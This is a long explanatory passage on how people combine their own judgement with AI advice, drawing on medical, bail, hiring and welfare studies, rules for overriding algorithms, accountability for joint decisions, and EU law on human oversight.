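Participants with AI were also less accurate and much more confident. Without money at stake, they answered about 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for those without AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Some participants must therefore have given up right answers they would have reached alone.

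Having money at stake made people somewhat more careful. They asked for less advice and overrode it more often, but the advice was still costly. In the last experiment, participants with the AI got 14% of the questions right and about 79% wrong, and lost an average of about 39 cents over six questions. Those without it got 27% right and 34% wrong, and lost about 4 cents.

These participants may have been reasonable. They could not have known that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, and most people have found that such systems answer simple factual questions correctly. With these stakes, answering was the better choice whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, so someone who trusted the AI that much was right to answer. Nobody has tested whether people's willingness to decline falls as much when the AI is usually right, though the drop would do much less harm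 then. The finding still applies to professional work, where a doctor who would have said "I'm not sure" and ordered another test may not do so once a fluent answer is on the screen.

### Good advice that people ignore

People also reject advice that would have helped them. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that experts do this more than beginners. For instance, experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. In another study, radiologists in two of three departments stopped using the AI because reconciling its output with their own reading was too much work.

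Underuse of this kind is often called algorithm aversion, a term that fits only if people would have accepted the same advice more readily from a person. People discount human advice too. A review cited by Marcoccia and colleagues found that they typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion when averaging the two would be more accurate. The low weight that radiologists gave the AI's evidence therefore doesn't prove that they were hostile to machines, and only 16% of those who took the final survey thought the AI was inaccurate. To show aversion, an experiment has to give people identical advice and change only the name of its source.

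The remedy depends on why staff discount the machine's advice. If they distrust it because it comes from software, evidence of the software's accuracy might persuade them. Staff who give too much weight to their own judgement, whether a person or a machine disagrees with them, first need to find out how often they are wrong.

### Who judges first

Having the person answer first gives the organisation the unaided judgements it needs for the tests described earlier, and gives the person a chance to notice a problem before reading a persuasive answer. It might also help people stay willing to say they don't know. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test this, as none of their participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

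But a person who answers first may cling to that answer, and the extra step takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, cases took an average of 688 seconds when the clinician went first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall scores didn't differ significantly either. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

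That advantage probably depends on how good the AI is. On a yes-or-no question, leaning towards the machine's answer helps if the machine is right in more than half of the disagreements and hurts if it is right in fewer. GPT-4 did considerably better than the clinicians on these six cases, so leaning towards it usually helped. With a weaker machine, or one that fails on an unfamiliar type of patient, leaning towards it would lower accuracy.

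The order also affects the machine. As noted in the previous section, a language model given a clinician's diagnoses often repeats them. Everett and colleagues found that this sometimes happened even when they told the model to ignore the clinician's answer. The simplest solution is to save both answers before sharing either. This adds little time when software can analyse the case in the background while the doctor reads it.

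An organisation that has to choose one order should have the person judge each case before seeing the machine's advice if it needs to monitor the person's contribution or if the person is the better judge. Showing the advice first makes more sense when the machine is clearly better and time is short, but the organisation then has no record of what the person would have decided alone. It can recover some of that information by hiding the advice on a random sample of cases.

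### What the machine should show

A verdict alone is quick to read but doesn't help the person decide whether to believe it. Showing the AI's confidence can help, as it did for the endoscopists described earlier, who followed a steady label far more often than a flickering one. The radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, but they were worse off when these were in the middle of the range. The endoscopists seem to have read an unsteady label as a reason to rely on themselves, whereas the radiologists treated a middling probability as new evidence of disease. A display could reduce this mistake by showing "the software cannot tell" instead of "40%", although that would hide information from anyone who can use the number properly.

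Explanations might help people check the advice or merely make it more persuasive. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for GPT-4's advice. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. Each of the other three saw GPT-4's output in one format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

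| What GPT-4 showed | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Five diagnoses with reasons | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the largest gain, 7.2 points more than a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians catch the AI's errors. Some of the advantage may instead come from more accurate advice, since the step-by-step version was right in 16 of the 20 cases and the single diagnosis in 15. The extra correct case alone could raise the accuracy of radiologists who followed the advice by up to 5 points. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and background, the advantage over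 the single diagnosis was no longer significant at the 5% level. To isolate the effect of the explanation, an experiment would have to keep the diagnosis the same in every format.

This result is compatible with the losses that Berger and colleagues found for explanations without feedback. Spitzer and colleagues compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, while the reanalysis compared each human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. An explanation can therefore improve a person's decisions even when the pair still does worse than the AI alone.

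A list of possible diagnoses can remind a doctor of a disease that neither the doctor nor the AI would have put first, and the list of five included the right diagnosis in 80% of cases. But the doctor then has to choose among them, and the radiologists gained little from having the list. A list is probably more useful for deciding which tests to order than for settling on one diagnosis.

### When the machine should stay silent

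If uncertain advice does harm, the machine could withhold it. In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised on either all of them or only some. The researchers told the second group that the AI would advise selectively, but chose the skipped decisions at random so that the advice was equally good in both groups. When the AI skipped some decisions, people who rated their own expertise highly accepted more of its advice, while those who rated it low tended to accept less.

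The reason appears to be effort. Confident users have to reconcile each piece of advice with their own opinion, and they get a rest when the AI offers none. They accepted advice less often over repeated decisions, even though it was always sound, but the decline was smaller when the AI skipped some decisions. People who find the decisions difficult just lose help when the AI doesn't advise them. A bank could therefore give experienced advisers a system that comments on only some decisions and trainees one that comments on all of them, though it should test people's actual skill before relying on how they describe themselves.

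Higher acceptance was good in this experiment because all the advice was appropriate. With an AI that makes mistakes, the same increase could lead people to accept more errors. A real system would also have to detect when it is likely to be wrong and withhold its advice, and the guessing rates reported earlier show that leading models differ greatly in this ability. Users may also misread silence. A radiologist who sees no mark on a scan may assume the software found no problem when it was only unsure, so the screen should distinguish between "nothing found" and "no opinion".

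Offering advice only on request protects people less than it might seem to. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with no money at stake requested advice on about five of the six questions. Their willingness to decline fell almost to zero, as it did when the advice appeared automatically.

### What feedback to give

Feedback on outcomes lets people learn when the machine fails and when they themselves fail. It works best when it is prompt and accurate, but in screening and lending it may come years late or never. If staff hear back only about cases that turned out badly, they may conclude that the machine is much worse than it is.

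Organisations can get around the delay by having people practise on past cases with known outcomes. The practice has to include enough of the machine's errors for people to see a pattern. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, 30 ordinary cases would contain one or two errors, and people would need about 1,000 cases to see 50. A training set can include extra errors to save time, but trainees then need to know the true error rate, or they will reject too much good advice when they return to ordinary work.

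Examples of the machine's output are not enough to teach people to use its advice well. Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists 50 X-rays with the AI's estimates and explained how the AI performed, and the radiologists still combined the evidence badly. Feedback should also cover the person's own record. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would gain from the AI. According to a later analysis that Agarwal and colleagues cite, radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more. A hospital could show each radiologist how often they were right when they disagreed with the software, separately for cases where they kept their own view and cases where they switched.

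## Setting rules for overriding the machine

When people make the final decision, an organisation needs rules for when they may override the machine's advice. Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians with formulas, gave the classic example of a justified override. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the formula, because they know without data that a broken leg will keep him at home. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because nobody in its data, perhaps several hundred people, had one.

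This override is safe because the fact is easy to check, nearly settles the question and isn't already reflected in the formula's inputs. Many facts that people treat as broken legs don't meet all three conditions. A loan officer may think an applicant's recent job change is decisive when it is already an input to the model, or when most people who change jobs repay their loans. Campagner and colleagues' formal version of Meehl's idea requires only that the person is sometimes right when the machine is wrong. That is nearly always true, but it doesn't mean the person can tell which cases those are.

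Real broken legs are rare, so most of the ones that even a careful person sees will be false. Suppose one loan applicant in a hundred has a broken leg that makes the model wrong, and the model is also wrong about 10% of the rest. In 1,000 applications, an officer spots nine of the ten broken legs but also mistakenly sees one in 5% of the other 990, or about 50. The model is wrong on about five of those 50. Her 59 overrides are therefore right about 14 times, or 24%, even though she catches nine in ten real broken legs. She may never find this out, because the bank doesn't learn whether the applicants she refuses would have repaid.

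### The break-even rule

How sure a person should be before overriding depends on what is at stake. Suppose that, compared with following the machine, a correct override gains *B* and a wrong one loses *C*. If *p* is the chance that the machine is wrong, an override has an expected gain of *pB* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which gives

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

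With *B* = 1 and *C* = 3, the threshold is 3/4, so the person should override only when the machine is more than 75% likely to be wrong. At 75%, 100 overrides gain 75 and lose 25 × 3 = 75. At 60%, they gain 60 and lose 40 × 3 = 120. When *B* and *C* are equal, the threshold is 50%, which matches the Human Correction condition described earlier. The formula is for yes-or-no decisions. With more options, the person must also choose the right alternative for an override to be correct.

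A threshold of 75% is hard to reach against a good machine. If the machine is wrong in 10% of cases, the odds that it is wrong start at 1 to 9 and have to rise to 3 to 1. The new fact must be 27 times as likely to turn up when the machine is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg easily passes this test, but an applicant's nervous manner almost certainly doesn't. The loan officer above could make only three false sightings among the 990 applicants without a broken leg and still meet the threshold.

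The threshold can also depend on which decision the judge is overriding. If a missed offence is three times as bad as a needless detention, a judge needs to be 75% sure that the machine is wrong before releasing someone it would detain, but only 25% sure before detaining someone it would release.

### Judges and hiring managers

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

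The study compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, to separate skill at picking defendants from leniency. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. As with the New York judges described earlier, they used the near-random assignment of defendants to judges and the results of lenient judges to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

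On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than releasing the same number of defendants at random, though the 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points. Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everybody.

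These results may not apply to judges who have more contact with defendants. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to notice unusual facts that the algorithm didn't take into account. Judges with unstated aims would also look less skilled than they are, although the results were similar across defendants' races, ages and charges.

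Hiring managers had similar trouble. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, followed 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. New workers stayed about 25% longer after the firms introduced it. But managers who more often hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one got workers who left sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in a manager's rate of such exceptions was associated with 6% to 7% shorter employment.

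The firms did not assign discretion at random, so the managers who made many exceptions may have had worse applicants. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. These differences are harder to explain by a poor applicant pool. However, the data don't record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because a green applicant turned the job down. Among workers whose output the firms measured, exceptions had no clear link with higher or lower productivity.

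### A randomised trial with a different result

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the hearings at which a judge would see a risk assessment and its recommendation. The judge then decided whether to require cash bail or release the person without a deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 76% when the judge had. The judge rejected 162 of the 335 recommendations for cash bail that the judge saw (48%) and 70 of the 613 for release (11%).

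Randomisation solves part of the missing-data problem. Suppose 80 of every 100 defendants would behave well if released without bail. If the judge releases 65 of those 80 without the assessment and 62 with it, the number given bail needlessly rises from 15 to 18. Researchers don't know that the number who would behave well is 80, but they know randomisation makes it about the same in both groups, so they can work out the increase of three.

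Seeing the assessment did not change the judge's error rate. For missed court dates and new violent crimes, always following the assessment would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made. The algorithm never decided alone in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for this difference, but the judge made fewer errors across the whole range.

The two court studies address different questions, though they seem to conflict on whether judges improve on an algorithm. The Wisconsin assessment recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge, deciding without it, required bail in 25%. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also suggests that the assessment's recommendations may be too harsh. The judge may therefore have done better just by being more lenient,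 an advantage that the bail study removes by holding the release rate fixed. If so, the county could get much of the benefit by changing the assessment's cut-off, without relying on a judge to correct it case by case.

### Catching a faulty score

People may do better when the machine's data is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child maltreatment, with help from a risk score of 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault gave the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's real history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen.

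The highest-risk cases carried a label that called for investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override it by closing the case. They overrode the label in 34% of all the cases that carried it and in 43% of those that had received it by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

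The screeners could hear the call and look up the family's records, so they often had the facts the model was missing. The study is good evidence that people can catch data errors when they have the original data, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a model that is working properly, because it treats the model's corrected score as the truth. The fault also didn't occur at random.

An override can change the outcome. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose scores were close to a boundary between two levels of supervision. Officers raised the recommended level for 1,254 of them and lowered it for 941. Of those whose level was raised, 55% were arrested again within three years, compared with 62% where officers followed the algorithm. Using the near-random assignment of officers, Assamidanov and Powell conclude that raising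 the level reduced reoffending and that lowering it had no significant effect. But closer supervision might reduce reoffending for anyone, so the result doesn't show that the officers chose the right people.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, finds that several recent studies report frequent overrides and that researchers are only beginning to isolate the reasons.

### Why some people override well

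The 10% of bail judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the rest. Years of experience, a law degree and work as a prosecutor didn't predict how well judges overrode the algorithm. Police work was the only background that did, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Skill was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between a judge's performance in the first and second halves of their cases, after allowing for noise.

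Private information seems to explain much of the difference between the two groups of judges, since both used the facts in the algorithm in almost the same way. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from those facts alone. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions, but the better judges outperformed theirs, so whatever else they considered was helping.

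Both groups had the same kind of extra information, so their results depended on which parts of it they used. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing than the better judges to release people with aggravating factors, which did predict it. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

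The weaker judges were also more influenced by vivid events. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. All of this evidence is tentative, because the estimates for individual judges are noisy and the better group is small. Still, it suggests training people to recognise which extra facts predict the outcome, instead of just giving them more facts.

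### Overrides and group disparities

Uneven overrides can create a disparity that wasn't in the machine's recommendations. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 80 of 100 Black defendants and 80 of 100 white defendants. If judges detain 15% of the Black defendants recommended for release but only 5% of the white ones, they end up releasing 68 Black defendants and 76 white defendants.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky ignored a tool's recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool was meant to reform bail, but it widened racial disparities and didn't increase releases overall. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the disparities also widened because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely. An organisation that checks only whether each judge is even-handed would miss this second cause.

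Based on the Georgia figures, officers raised supervision for about one in six Black parolees and one in eight white parolees. This difference doesn't prove bias, because the parolees whose supervision they raised also had more violent convictions on average than those for whom they followed the algorithm. In Allegheny County, the tool did not significantly change racial disparities.

Discretion can also narrow a racial gap. Among white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, about a third of the bail judges had a smaller difference in release rates than the algorithm did. These judges also tended to be the more accurate ones.

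### Five override rules

None of these studies randomly assigned staff to different override rules, so any choice between the rules rests partly on reasoning.

Free discretion lets people act on facts that nobody foresaw, but most of the bail judges and many of the hiring managers used it badly. It makes most sense for staff whose past overrides have turned out well.

Requiring a written reason for each override adds little work. The person should name the fact and its source before the outcome is known, so that a colleague can check whether it is true and whether the model already uses it. But if only overrides need a reason, it becomes easier to follow the machine even when it is wrong. People already have a motive to follow it. Albright, an economist, found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges would get less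 of the blame for a mistake. More scrutiny doesn't necessarily help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. An organisation can reduce this incentive by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff followed the machine.

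A second reviewer can turn a net loss from overrides into a net gain. Suppose 60 of 100 proposed overrides are right, with *B* = 1 and *C* = 3. Carrying out all of them gives a net loss of 60. If a reviewer approves 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, 54 right and 8 wrong overrides remain, for a net gain of 30. A reviewer who approves everything adds only delay. Reviewers may also mainly approve overrides that feel safe. In the bail study, pretrial officers could recommend an override with a supervisor's approval, and nearly all of these recommendations were to detain.

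Hoffman and colleagues raise the idea of limiting the number of overrides. A limit makes people save overrides for their strongest cases, but it also restricts the few who override well. It would be harmful during a fault like the one in Allegheny County, when many scores are wrong at once, so overrides that correct documented data errors shouldn't count towards the limit.

With a closed list of grounds, the organisation decides in advance which reasons justify an override. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) mentions errors in the data and unusual facts about the case as possible grounds. The list has to name kinds of facts rather than specific facts, because nobody would have thought to include a broken leg. An entry such as "A verified fact that the model does not use and that makes its prediction very unlikely to hold" would cover the professor's leg and exclude a hunch. Any aims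 that the organisation has left to people's judgement need their own entry, since accuracy can't show whether overrides made for those aims were justified.

A reasonable starting point is a short list of this kind, a written reason for each override, and a second reviewer for overrides in the direction where a mistake would do the most harm. A limit on overrides can wait until the records show that someone is overriding too freely.

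### Reading an override log

An override log should cover every case, not only the overrides, and record the machine's recommendation, the person's decision and reason, and later the outcome. The override rate alone is little help in judging whether the overrides were right. In the table, three officers each handle 1,000 cases, of which the machine gets 100 wrong, and each officer overrides it 100 times.

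| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides in the 100 cases where the machine was wrong | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| Overrides in the 900 cases where it was right | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Net result with *B* = 1 and *C* = 3 | +20 | −140 | −260 |

Officer C is unselective, overriding 10% of cases whether the machine is right or wrong. Officer B is selective, overriding the machine's errors six times as often as its correct answers, but still does harm because only 40% of B's overrides are right. Only Officer A passes the 75% threshold.

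Twenty overrides are too few to judge one person by, so an organisation may have to judge a whole team together or wait a year for more data. The accuracy estimates used for deferral have the same problem.

Some people also have more opportunities to override than others. Hoffman and colleagues allow for this by counting every pair in which a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and left out a higher-rated one, then dividing by the largest number possible. Suppose a manager has four green (higher-rated) and two yellow (lower-rated) applicants for three jobs, and hires two greens and one yellow. That makes two pairs, because the yellow was hired ahead of two greens. Hiring both yellows and one green would have made six, so the manager's exception rate is one in three. The average rate in their data was 22%.

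Organisations often can't observe the outcomes of overrides in one direction. If staff refuse a loan that the machine recommended, for example, no one learns whether the borrower would have repaid it. Where the stakes are low enough, an organisation can let the machine's recommendation stand in a random tenth of proposed overrides and compare the results. Where that would be wrong, as with detention, it can compare staff who receive similar cases, as the bail study did.

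Some warning signs appear before outcomes are known. Overrides may jump after a shocking case elsewhere, as they did among the weaker judges. In their written reasons, staff may keep citing facts that the model already uses, or they may override one group's favourable recommendations more often than another's. If many people override the same kind of recommendation for the same reason, the model probably needs correcting, and the organisation should check the model's inputs and cut-off before blaming staff.

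## Assigning accountability for a joint decision

Override rules set out who may depart from the machine's recommendation, but not who is responsible for a decision that turns out to be wrong. Organisations often have a named person sign each decision and call that person accountable. "Accountable" can mean that the person must explain the decision, is liable for any harm it causes, or has the power to change it.

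### Explanation, liability and control

Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan, an officer signs the refusal, and the applicant complains. The officer has to explain the decision because she is the person the applicant can phone. If the refusal was unlawful, a court will probably make the bank pay, not her. But the people who controlled the result may be the managers who set the model's cut-off and question every officer who lends below it.

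A doctor in a one-person practice who examines a patient and chooses the treatment has all three kinds of accountability. A joint procedure tends to separate them, which causes problems. An officer who must explain a refusal but sees only a score can tell the applicant that the score was too low, but not why. If a radiologist is liable for missed cancers but the hospital decides how many scans she reads in a day, the hospital can speed up the work while she bears part of the risk.

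### The case for a human decider

One argument for keeping a person in charge starts from what we owe to people we harm. Someone who loses a benefit or goes to jail can demand reasons from whoever made the decision, and can expect them to admit a mistake, put it right and accept a penalty. A language model can write reasons and even an apology, but it loses nothing if the decision was wrong. On this view, if no person made the decision, the person affected has nobody to hold to account, even if the decision was accurate.

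Reuben Binns, who studies law and computing, similarly argues that treating people as individuals requires considering each case on its own merits, which takes human judgement. A model can only compare an applicant with past applicants who had similar records.

The best reply is that people can answer for a procedure without judging every case, as in the screening programmes discussed earlier. The director of a benefits agency can hear appeals against its model's decisions and resign if the model fails. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may serve people better than a right to a human one. A claimant might well choose an accurate machine decision with a good appeals process over a worse decision by a tired official.

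This reply seems right for mechanical cases, such as checking a date of birth, but weaker where much depends on facts outside the record. It also relies heavily on appeals. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 100 people and one in ten appeals. Even if every appeal succeeds, 90 people still have the wrong decision. An agency that uses appeals as its main safeguard therefore needs to check a random sample of the cases that nobody contests.

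### The moral crumple zone

Naming a person can also make accountability worse. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people may blame an accident on a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

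One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the affected tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank that stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". But managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and had told workers to use money-saving shortcuts when testing valves.

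Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes a similar argument about public policy. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because agencies and vendors can point to the human check instead of fixing the tool. If something goes wrong, the front-line worker who failed to catch it is easy to blame.

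Green discusses a 2020 arrest in Detroit that fits this pattern. Police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed after facial recognition software matched his photograph to an image of the thief. Officers were supposed to treat the match only as a lead and investigate further. That requirement didn't protect Williams, but it let people blame the arrest on police work rather than the software.

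A defender of human oversight can reply that operators sometimes have control and neglect to use it. Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber's weak safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. It seems unfair that she alone faced a criminal penalty, but it doesn't follow that she should have faced none. If safety drivers could never be blamed, they would have less reason to watch the road.

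The reply works only where the person could have changed the result. Elish's and Green's arguments are therefore strongest against review in name only, and an organisation that wants to rely on a human check has to show that the reviewer can change the result.

### What real review needs

A reviewer needs the authority to change the decision, in practice as well as on paper. An officer who may legally reverse a refusal but must defend each reversal to a hostile manager has little authority. The reviewer also needs information beyond the machine's output, such as the original documents or a phone call with the applicant. Without it, she can check only whether the recommendation looks plausible. To be competent, she must know both the subject and how the machine tends to fail.

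The reviewer also needs enough time for each case. If she has 400 cases in a 480-minute day and takes no breaks, she has 72 seconds for each. Whether that is enough depends on the work. A radiologist who reads 50 screening mammograms an hour, the pace assumed in the Swedish trial's estimate of staff savings, also has 72 seconds for each. But 72 seconds is too short to read a 40-page benefits file or phone the claimant.

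If a proper review of such a file takes ten minutes, one person can do 48 a day, so 400 cases would need nine reviewers. An agency that can't pay nine people could have one reviewer spend 30 seconds on each of the 360 simplest cases, which takes three hours, and use the other five hours for the 40 hardest, at 7.5 minutes each. This plan depends on someone identifying the hard cases, which is the problem of deferral again. The agency should also say openly that the 360 simple cases got only a quick look.

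An organisation can test all four conditions together by secretly adding cases with known errors to a reviewer's work. If the reviewer catches only 2 of 20 errors, the review exists almost in name only. Checking ordinary records takes less effort and can also point to a problem. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer who approves all 400 cases in a day has probably let about 20 errors through.

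### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. Although it used a fixed formula rather than machine learning, it shows what can happen when an agency removes human checking. The scheme compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no further evidence, the system could calculate a debt by spreading the annual figure evenly over the year.

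Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for 13 fortnights. Robodebt's formula spreads her income over all 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each, including the 13 when she earned nothing. Her payslips would have shown the mistake. Officials had previously investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records, but Robodebt largely left people to disprove their debts.

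In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money and pay a further A$112 million. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can call witnesses, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that such debts might have no legal basis.

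Having an employee sign each debt notice would probably not have solved the problem. An employee who saw only the averaged figure would have had no reason to doubt it, and even an employee who doubted it could not have changed the formula. The officials and ministers who chose averaging and kept using it had that power.

### Insurance denials in American courts

Two American lawsuits concern insurers that promised to have doctors make decisions. Neither court has ruled on whether the doctors' review was genuine, so what follows includes allegations that the companies dispute.

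Patients insured by UnitedHealth allege that it used a program called nH Predict to deny them care in nursing facilities. Their insurance documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make such decisions, and the surviving claims rest on that promise. UnitedHealth says the claim that the program makes coverage decisions is a "faulty premise". The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation into how often the company denied care after a hospital stay. The investigation found that the denial rate more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs the program, in 2019. The increase is consistent with the allegation, but doctors applying a stricter policy could also have caused it.

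The order requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how it trained, evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations, what its internal AI review board did, and who was involved in issuing the denials. It does not have to produce the program's source code. This seems sensible, because the code can't show whether a doctor was free to disagree with the program's result, while a staff bonus for following the program could show this clearly. In May 2026, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set new deadlines for deciding whether the case can go ahead on behalf of all affected patients.

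The other lawsuit concerns Cigna's PxDx process, which compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. According to Courthouse News, the case followed a ProPublica report that one Cigna doctor had denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, the patients allege that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. At that speed, 60,000 claims take 20 hours. A doctor who spent an entire 160-hour working month on them would have 9.6 seconds for each.

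Cigna disputes the 1.2 seconds and, in its answer to the complaint, denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). It states that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the relevant policy before approving a denial, and would reverse a denial on appeal if they received evidence that the treatment was necessary. Its best argument is that some claims need very little judgement. If a policy covers a test for only three diagnoses and the claim lists a fourth, a doctor may need only a few seconds to confirm the mismatch. But the doctor won't discover in a few seconds that the clinic typed the wrong code or that the patient is an exception. The judge dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but let other claims proceed, and in August 2026 the two sides were still asking for more time (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026).

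### The law in December 2026

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

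The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything. European data protection authorities tried to close it in 2018. Their guidelines require that oversight be more than "a token gesture" and that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the loophole further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On the agency's argument, the agency could escape Article 22 because it didn't refuse the loan, and the lender usually couldn't explain how the score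 had been calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The ruling gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. But if an organisation's staff follow a score in nearly every case, its decisions may still be covered by Article 22 even though a person signs them.

The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating how companies design and use the systems. As adopted in 2024, its Article 14 requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum time for overseers to spend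 on each case.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.
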